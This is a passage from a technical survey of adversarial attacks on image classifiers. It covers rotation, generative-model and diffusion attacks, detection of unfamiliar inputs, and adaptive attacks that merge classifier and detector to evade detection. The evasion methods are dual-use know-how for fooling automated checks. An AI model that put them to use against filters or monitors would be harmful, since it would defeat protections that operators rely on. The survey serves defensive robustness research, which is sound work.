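On the left the attacker commits first and the defender trains in response, while on the right the order is reversed. Each player does at least as well moving second as moving first, and the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose the pirate has only two tricks, mirroring and cropping, and the site can tune its detector to catch either one but not both. The site then catches every stream if the pirate moves first, but none if the site does.

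In Mądry's formula for adversarial training, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. The same order applies to any claim that a defence withstands adaptive attacks. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers on detecting adversarial images did not state who moves first. Other researchers later broke those detectors with attacks designed to evade them, although some of the detectors might still have been useful against an attacker who could not respond. Spam filtering falls between these two cases because both sides keep responding to each other. A spam filter can be worth having even if spammers will eventually get round it, provided its owner can update it quickly.

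### The case for small perturbations

A major practical advantage of small perturbations is that a program can score them without human judges, because the correct label carries over from the original image. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant their 2014 test as a toy problem of this kind, and hoped that its solutions would also work on harder problems.

By 2018, defences against small changes to an image still did not work against attackers who could supply any recognisable input. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its own limit of 0.3 per pixel. They let the background pixels take any value but left every pixel on or near the digit alone. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. They then drew a straight line at a random angle across the image, without using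 any knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. Members of the public also fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, with pictures that included a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

A network that fails against small changes to an image also fails against an attacker with more freedom, so the toy problem is still a reasonable first test. But training a network to pass it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. According to RobustBench, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.9% of ordinary images and an undefended one 5.2%, so this attacker would need about 8 tries on average against the defended network and 19 against the undefended one.

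Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper prints his view separately. He thinks the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each image, a tiny part of the input space, but an undefended network nearly always makes an error there. He thinks operators should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly.

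The RobustBench figures allow a rough version of that calculation. Suppose a fraction p of inputs comes from small-perturbation attackers and all errors are equally bad. The undefended network is then right on 94.78(1 − p)% of inputs, and Mądry's on (87.14(1 − p) + 44.04p)%. Mądry's network does better once p exceeds about 15%. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the best on that ranking, the threshold is about 1.5%. Robust training is therefore worthwhile at a much lower rate of such attacks than in 2018, but only for operators whose attackers keep to small perturbations, which the pirate has no reason to do.

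### Rotations and translations

Tilting a picture is about the simplest way to leave the small-perturbation set. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker just three numbers to choose, an angle θ and a shift of δu pixels across and δv pixels up or down:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)$$

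where T rotates and shifts the image x, and L is the network's loss for the correct label y. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. A viewer would notice many of these changes but would still recognise the object, so they are content-preserving rather than indistinguishable.

An attacker who chooses only two shifts and an angle can try nearly every combination. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gave 775 versions of each image, and counted the network as wrong on an image if it misclassified any version. Accuracy dropped from 99% to 26% on the MNIST digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

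Gradients were much less useful. As the angle or shift changes, the loss rises and falls through many separate peaks, and an attacker who climbs the nearest peak often gets stuck on a low one. A defence can therefore look strong merely because its designers tested it with gradients. For small pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that runs from different starting points ended at similar losses. Grid search needs only the network's outputs, and even ten random tries are often enough, so the attack suits someone who knows nothing about the target.

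Training on randomly rotated and shifted images, the obvious remedy, largely solved the problem for MNIST but helped only slightly on the other two collections. Engstrom and colleagues did better by drawing ten random versions of each training image and training on the one the network handled worst, and by having the finished network classify several random versions of each input and take a majority vote. Under the strongest attack, their best ImageNet network classified 56% of images correctly, compared with 34% for a network whose only defence was training on random rotations and shifts. An attacker who combined rotations and shifts with small pixel changes did more damage than with either alone.

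### Searching a generative model

Rotation attacks alter an existing photograph, but the attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) needs no starting image. The paper defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier and people disagree. This definition includes small-perturbation examples that still look realistic.

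Their difficulty was producing new images whose correct labels they knew, so they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. A generator g turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In the variant they chose, the generator also receives a class y, and an auxiliary classifier c checks that the image shows that class. The possible values of z make up the latent space, and a small move in it can change a digit's slant or thickness without changing which digit it is.

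Say the attacker wants a 3 that the target network reads as an 8. Call 3 the source class s and 8 the target class t, and write f(t | x) for the probability that the target network gives to class t on image x. Starting from a random point z⁰, the attacker looks for the z that minimises

$$-\log f(t\mid g(z,s))\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i}\big[d_i-\epsilon\big]_+\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(s\mid g(z,s))$$

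where $d_i$ is how far the i-th of the m entries of z has moved from its starting value, and the brackets with a plus sign turn any negative number into 0. The term with f is small when the target network confidently reads the image as an 8. On its own it could lead the search to an image that really does look like an 8, which would fool nobody. The term with c works against this by requiring the auxiliary classifier to go on reading the image as a 3. It helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume rather than prove. The middle term costs nothing while no entry has moved by more than ε, and grows once one does. Without it, the search might arrive at the same image every time. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Some runs also added a faint pixel-level perturbation, or "noise", to the generated image.

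None of this guarantees that a person sees a 3. Song and colleagues therefore asked five online workers to label each image, with the option of saying it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote. The majority vote was right for 99.6% of ordinary digits. The table gives results for three networks with adversarial training. SVHN contains street photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task was to classify celebrity faces as male or female.

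| Network's task | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of small-perturbation attack | Success of generated images | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry's network) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The 10.4% is the share of test images that an attacker could make the network misread through small changes. The 85.2% is the share of generated images, made to fool the network, that people labelled as intended. The two figures therefore don't show that the second attack is eight times as strong. The 85.2% mostly measures how well the generator draws, and gives little indication of how common such errors are. The result does show that a network can resist nearly every small change to the test images and still misread many legible digits.

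Mathematical guarantees did not prevent these attacks either, because they cover only the same small neighbourhoods around existing images. One digit classifier had a proof that attacks of size 0.1 could succeed on at most 5.8% of images. People gave the intended label to 88.8% of the images generated to fool it. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover these images.

Workers shown a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits transferred rather poorly to other networks. Those made without added noise to fool Mądry's network caused error rates of 5% to 23% on five other digit classifiers, and with added noise the highest rate was 37%. An attacker who can't examine the target would have a harder time than the table suggests.

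### Generators that adapt, and diffusion models

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested whether a defender could train on the generated images, as Mądry had trained on perturbed ones. They used a faster attack, adjusting the generator to produce misleading images rather than searching for each one separately. This was 400 to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

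Training for realism and training to fool the target classifier changed the generator's parameters in nearly opposite directions. Dunn and colleagues therefore trained the generator only for realism at first, then added a reward for fooling the target, but still trained for realism alone on a random share of the steps. When the target was a digit classifier with proven resistance to small perturbations, people gave the intended label to 80% of the images that fooled it.

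For the defence, they repeatedly tuned a fresh copy of the generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After 30 rounds, the classifier had learned to handle the earlier batches, but a generator newly tuned against it could still fool it with more than 80% of its images. This test used simple digits, and with more rounds the generator might eventually have stopped finding new images that fooled the classifier. The same tuning method worked on ImageNet, where it fooled a standard classifier more than 99% of the time after only 40 steps. But tuning typically reduced a standard score of image quality from 70 to 12, so people might not recognise many of those images.

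According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), poor image quality limited the early GAN attacks in general. Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) start from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a hamster" and adjust the numbers that represent the word "hamster" until a classifier mislabels the generated image. They report a misclassification rate of 79%, but the last stage of their method adds an ordinary bounded pixel perturbation, so that figure combines the effects of the old and new kinds of attack.

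In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect. Their program compresses a real photograph into a diffusion model's internal representation and runs the model part of the way towards noise. It then adds an adjustable change, runs the model back to a clean image, and tests the result on a substitute classifier, whose gradient it uses to improve the change. Earlier attacks had to store every intermediate step in memory to compute this gradient, which limited them to a few steps. Pan and colleagues made each step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute the steps instead of storing them. They also confine the change to the coarse structure of the representation because, they argue, different classifiers rely on similar broad shapes but differ over fine detail. They report higher success rates than earlier diffusion attacks.

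Both groups still score their attacks partly on imperceptibility, a requirement for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real use. An image of a hamster generated from text has no original to compare it with, so "imperceptible" can only mean that the image looks natural.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest with no distance limit, in which human judges decide whether an attack is fair. A defender submits a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and publishes its code and parameters. Attackers may then send it any image. The defence is broken if every judge agrees that an image is unambiguously a bird and the model outputs "bicycle", or the other way round. A single such image is enough, so the contest directly tests worst-case error. The first model to remain unbroken for 90 days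 would win half of the prize pool.

Allowing models to abstain, or decline to answer, made the goal conceivable. A model could abstain on every hostile image, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. It could therefore win by refusing anything unfamiliar, which the organisers accepted. An operator might be less willing to accept a system that turns away up to a fifth of its ordinary inputs. New entries also had to withstand every image that had broken an earlier one, so defenders could learn from past attacks, but attackers could still create new images after a defence was submitted.

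The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that made small pixel changes and Engstrom's grid of rotations and shifts. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results, counting only the 80% of images on which each model was most confident. An ordinary ImageNet network from Google scored 100% on unaltered pictures and 92.2% on the rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and all three attacks.

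The main contest appears never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020, preserved by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and "preparing to launch" the full version. The project's files last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples* still gave that date after an update in December 2025. The perfect score therefore comes only from the warm-up, where the attacks were set before the defences were built, so it is weak evidence that anyone can build such a model. Brown and colleagues had predicted that the warm-up would attract defences tailored to its three attacks.

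### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender who cannot foresee the attack might still train on a wider set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the distance between pixel values with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate, known as LPIPS, comes from a neural network. It feeds both images through the network, collects the values φ that its internal layers compute, rescales them, and measures how far apart they are:

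$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training is Mądry's method with this distance in place of the pixel norm, so the permitted set is all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A slight rotation or change of tint changes many pixel values a lot but barely affects φ, so it falls within the same limit as faint noise.

To check that the distance matches human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at different strengths, the share of people who answered "different" correlated strongly with the distance (0.94).

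They then tested their networks on five attacks not used in training: pixel changes under the ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ limits, changes to compressed JPEG data, small warps of shape, and shifts of colour. The figures below are accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An image counts under "all five" only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | All five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
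|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Improving accuracy from 12.3% to 32.5% without training on any of the five attacks is a real advance. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training reached 27.8% against four of them together, while training directly on those four reached 21.4% and took about four times as long.

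But at 32.5% accuracy, the network still misclassifies about two images in three, and its accuracy on unaltered images is more than 16 points lower than with ordinary training. The last column shows results for a stronger attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, which searches the whole perceptual neighbourhood more thoroughly than the quick version they used in training. It reduced the accuracy of their best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% and that of their best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%. Much of the protection therefore depends on the attacker using one of the five weaker methods.

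The neighbourhood also contains only changes to a given photograph that people would hardly notice, which is roughly the indistinguishable set, so it is much smaller than the word "unseen" might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it excludes conspicuous patches. It would also exclude the pirate's wide border and a digit that a generator produces from scratch.

Later progress is easier to document for small perturbations than for unseen attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improves on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal features and trains on its synthetic images. Separate tests are needed to show whether such gains carry over to other kinds of attack. In Laidlaw's experiments, training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under that attack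 from 0% to 55.7%, but accuracy under all five attacks tested rose only from 0% to 0.5%.

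## 2019 to 2026: Errors on natural images and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Unusual images also reach a network when nobody is attacking it. Lenses get dirty, snow falls, and people photograph things that weren't in the training data. Since 2019, researchers have used several test sets built around ImageNet to measure the errors networks make on such images.

### Computed corruptions

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which tests networks on image damage that a program can imitate. They applied 15 types of corruption, including blur, weather effects and digital defects, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. Every image therefore has 75 damaged versions, all with the original label. A network's score is an average over all of these versions, with no search for the most harmful one, so ImageNet-C measures average error under a shifted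 distribution.

Current networks still have trouble with this kind of damage. A vision foundation model is a general-purpose network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings.

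### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for unmodified photographs that networks get wrong. They collected many images, ran a fixed model on them, and kept only those on which it failed, a method called adversarial filtration.

For ImageNet-A, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any error would be a bad one, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, using the labels users had given them, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. If either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, then selected clear photographs of a single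 subject by hand. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 remained after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand. The full set contains 7,500 images.

DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified 2.16% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right on ImageNet-A.

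ImageNet-O tests whether a network can detect that an image belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, removed the images in the 1,000 standard classes, and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence. They selected the final 2,000 images by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which is not a standard class, although the similar-looking triceratops is.

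To score a network, they mixed these images with ordinary ones and ranked them all by the network's confidence, lowest first. A good detector puts the unknown images first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 16.7% for a random one, because one image in six is unknown. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, slightly worse than chance.

| Network | ImageNet-A: accuracy | ImageNet-O: detection (chance is 16.7%) |
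|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2.63% | 16.58% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Adversarial training against small perturbations lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.41%, and better network designs raised accuracy further. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that a much larger network trained on a huge collection of extra images had reached 83.7% by 2020, not far below the human estimate. They warn that extra images from the internet may share their origin with ImageNet-A, so part of such a gain could come from overlap.

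### The fairness of filtering against one model

The test is biased against the original ResNet-50 because Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every image it classified correctly. Its 0% score is therefore uninformative.

DenseNet-121 classified only 2.16% of the images correctly, almost exactly the score of a ResNet-50 retrained from scratch. If its mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, it would have classified about 90% correctly. The filtering therefore selected photographs that are hard for a whole generation of networks, not just the two used as filters.

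Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, repeated the exercise for object detectors, using the network EfficientDet-D7 as the filter. EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision, a standard score that combines finding objects with naming them, fell from 53.4 on ordinary images to 13.6 on the filtered ones. RetinaNet, which had no part in the filtering, fell from 39.2 to 11.1, and YOLOv3 from 33.0 to 10.0. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than old ones, since EfficientDet-D7 did about as well as the much older Faster R-CNN, which scored 13.5. That comparison is biased against EfficientDet-D7, because the filter selected images on which that network made confident errors.

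The objection is also right that 2% accuracy on the remaining dragonfly photographs doesn't estimate how often dragonflies fool a network, because the ResNet-50 filter had removed 89% of the photographs before anybody began choosing by hand. The figure is closer to a measure of what an attacker can do by choosing among genuine photographs. The seller of banned goods could run a hundred pictures through a free public network, post those it gets wrong, and have a good chance of fooling a filter the seller has never seen.

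### Cluttered backgrounds

ImageNet-A is difficult partly because of what surrounds the object. Li and colleagues noticed that the objects are often small, in cluttered scenes or in odd places, such as a stingray lying on a shore. For 100 of the images, they mapped which regions most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the images the network got wrong, those regions did not overlap the object.

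Li and colleagues then had volunteers crop the images to the object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network stretches every input to a fixed size. With the object kept at roughly its original size, accuracy was 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlargement.

The 0% starting point exaggerates this gain. The filter kept only images that ResNet-50 got wrong, so almost any change to them could only raise its score. But ResNeXt-101, which was not used for filtering, also improved, from 5.85% to 34.80%. The effect is real, although Li and colleagues separated the effects of background and size only for ResNet-50.

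Backgrounds do not explain all of these errors. Li and colleagues made a set of 3,286 images, cropped so that the object filled a normal share of the picture. They excluded images whose object ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. Two trained people labelled 600 of the images and got 79.5% and 76.7% right, while the best network tested got 49.57% right on the full set.

Lau and colleagues found that changing the background had little effect on the class their detector assigned. This conflicts less with Li's result than it seems to, because a detector locates the object before classifying it. When Li and colleagues turned ResNeXt-101 into a detector, its accuracy on the original ImageNet-A images was 22.31%, compared with 7.43% as a plain classifier at the same resolution.

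### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

If a network can't classify every strange image correctly, it might at least abstain, as the bird-or-bicycle contest allowed. This requires out-of-distribution detection, which gives each input x a score s(x) for how unfamiliar it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses the input or passes it to a person.

The standard baseline uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number $z_k$ for each class k, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

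$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system rejects an input if the largest probability is too low. This rule is weak because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, even if the image shows none of them. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph of a cat scores of 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and gives a photograph of a fish scores of 2 and −4. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 99.8% for both images.

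The energy score keeps the information that the softmax discards:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

With the constant T set to 1, the cat has an energy of about −10 and the fish about −2. Higher energy means less total evidence for the known classes, so a detector with a threshold of −5 would accept the cat and reject the fish. Other detectors use the network's internal features instead of its outputs, and measure how far these features lie from those of the training images. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

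How well a detection score works depends heavily on the type of unfamiliar input. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared 16 detectors on ImageNet classifiers. With one classifier, RegNet, an energy-score threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar nature photographs from iNaturalist also flagged 7.7% of ordinary images. When the unfamiliar images came from classes that closely resemble the known ones, catching 95% of them meant flagging 62% of ordinary images.

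### False alarms when attacks are rare

The usual way to set a detector's threshold is to accept a fixed rate of false alarms, often 5% of ordinary inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) used this method with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The Mahalanobis detector caught 70% of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 98% of images altered by projected gradient descent. Softmax confidence caught 53% of the house numbers but none of the attacked images, because the attack had made the network assign high confidence to its wrong answers.

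A 98% detection rate sounds excellent, but suppose a website receives a million photographs a day and 100 of them come from attackers. If π is the share of attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches and a the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged photograph is really an attack is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}=\frac{98}{98+49{,}995}\approx 0.2\%$$

The site's staff would have to look through about 50,000 photographs a day to find 98 attacks. If the site refused flagged photographs automatically, it would turn away one honest user in twenty. For even half of the flagged photographs to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the rate of attack. Setting the threshold to produce so few false alarms would also let more attacks through. These figures are for attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

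### Ten detectors defeated in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows how it works but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector but used a strong attack. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector.

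One of the detectors, by Gong and colleagues, was a second network that had learned to separate ordinary images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits it was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's number for class i out of N, and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. They defined

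$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

The extra class N + 1 stands for "attack". If the detector flags the image, the factor $Z_D(x)+1$ is greater than 1, so the extra class gets the highest number. If the detector accepts the image, the factor is below 1, and an ordinary class does. An attacker who makes G classify a picture of a 3 as an 8 has fooled both the classifier and the detector. Any standard attack can run on G as if it were a single network.

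The attack succeeded every time. The average change, measured as straight-line distance, rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%. Carlini and Wagner report that they also evaded the detectors without knowing their parameters, using attacks built against similar detectors they had trained.

They stress that the form of the function matters. G is mostly linear, which suits gradient methods, while a more obvious choice often made a detector look far stronger than it was. Anyone testing their own detector therefore has to try hard to break it.

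Other researchers have bypassed many kinds of defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that later studies defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and all of another thirteen published between 2018 and 2020.

### Detectors in 2026

Gursoy and Mansard designed their detector, TriScore, on the principle that several checks are harder for an attacker to satisfy than one. It combines an energy score, a measure of how close the network is to changing its answer, and a test of whether the answer stays the same after the image is mirrored and cropped. Against ten attacks aimed only at the classifier, TriScore had the best average ranking of the 16 detectors on each of the four networks they tried.

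They then attacked it adaptively, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Their attack looks for

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,s(x')$$

where L is the classifier's loss, s is the detector's score and λ sets how much effort goes into evasion. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector let through, with the threshold at 5% false alarms.

| Network | Attack on the classifier alone | Adaptive attack, best λ |
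|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T is the worst protected model in the second column, although it looks the best protected in the first. The choice of λ also matters greatly. At λ = 4, the attack on RegNet puts so much weight on evasion that it succeeds only 14.8% of the time, and a careless tester could have reported that figure as proof of robustness. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it.

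Borji got a similar result with the opposite kind of image, one altered so heavily that people no longer recognise it but the network still gives it the original label. Five volunteers recognised about 8% of the most heavily altered images. The softmax and energy scores flagged none of them, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective, with a very small weight, cut detection from 100% to 0% without reducing the attack's success. The resulting images also evaded a second detector fitted to different data.

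Some results are more favourable to detection. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that was trained only on projected gradient descent attacks and still did well on four others. This is useful against attackers who use a published method unchanged, but none of the four attacks targeted the detector itself. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found leading detectors highly vulnerable to attacks on their scores. An attacker can lower the score to get a strange image accepted, or raise it to get an ordinary one rejected. The paper's remedy takes the median score over many noisy copies of the image and also treats large variation among the copies as a warning sign. It beat earlier methods by up to 40 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and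 100 is perfect.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, report the most encouraging test of an adaptive attack. They checked whether the network's answer stayed the same after six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On the same scale, this check scored 83 at separating attacked images from clean ones, while softmax confidence scored 37, worse than guessing. An attacker who also optimised for stable answers could evade the check, but then fooled the classifier much less often, so the check still makes attacks harder. On clean data, it was worse than softmax confidence at spotting the network's mistakes, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

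*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr has explained why. Suppose a classifier and detector together accept and correctly label a clean image x, and either correctly label or refuse every image within distance ε of it. Given an attacked image x′ within ε/2 of x, we can search everything within ε/2 of x′ for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in range. Any image the search finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

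The search turns the pair into a classifier that resists attacks of size ε/2 without refusing any input, although the search could take an impractical amount of computing. A detector that worked for 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, so such a claim about a detector deserves suspicion.

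### Chance shifts and deliberate attacks

If a new phone tints every photograph yellow, the detector misses a fixed share of its photographs, because the phone does not change in response to the detector. The operator can measure that share from a sample and reduce it by moving the threshold. An attacker, however, can wait until the operator has set the threshold and then look for an image that the detector misses.

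Chance shifts also affect many inputs at once, so the operator can detect them from averages. Suppose the tint raises the unfamiliarity score by a tenth of its normal standard deviation, too little to make any single photograph look suspicious. The average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard deviation a hundredth the size of a single score's, so the tint would move the average by ten of its own standard deviations, which the operator would easily detect. One hostile photograph among 10,000 would barely change the average.

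Stateful detectors store past inputs and look for runs of similar ones, which can expose attackers who need many queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past such a detector only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that this defeats the purpose of the attack. That is true only if the attacker needs the change to be subtle, and Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of that.

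An attacker who searches for inputs on a different model sends the target no queries during the search. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ImageNet-O pictures using only a ResNet-50 and its confidence, without changing any pixels or querying DenseNet-121. Those pictures still reduced the detection of unfamiliar inputs with DenseNet-121 to chance.

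## 2019 to 2026: Why networks fail on noise, on unusual images and under attack

A network may misread a photograph because the camera added noise, because the subject is in an unusual setting, or because an attacker changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. If these errors share a cause, one remedy might reduce them all, and making a network more reliable in fog would also make it harder to attack. Since 2019 researchers have proposed three main explanations for the errors. One is that attacks are a consequence of the ordinary errors networks make on noisy images. Another is that networks respond to patterns in the data that people cannot see. The most recent is that a network will accept an enormous range of images as, say, a cat.

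### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether it is surprising that errors lie so close to ordinary images, given how often networks get noisy images wrong. Their argument starts with a linear model that classifies an image x₀ correctly. They add random noise to each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from x₀.

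Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ in noise is

$$\mu=\Pr[\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)>d]=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The inverse is negative for any error rate under one half, which makes d positive.

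If a model gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise typically has length σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. With only three pixel values, it would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

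Reducing a network's error rate in noise does surprisingly little to protect it from attack. If the error rate falls 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance an attacker has to cover to reach the nearest error only roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48.

### How closely real networks fit

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its nearest errors were somewhat farther away than predicted.

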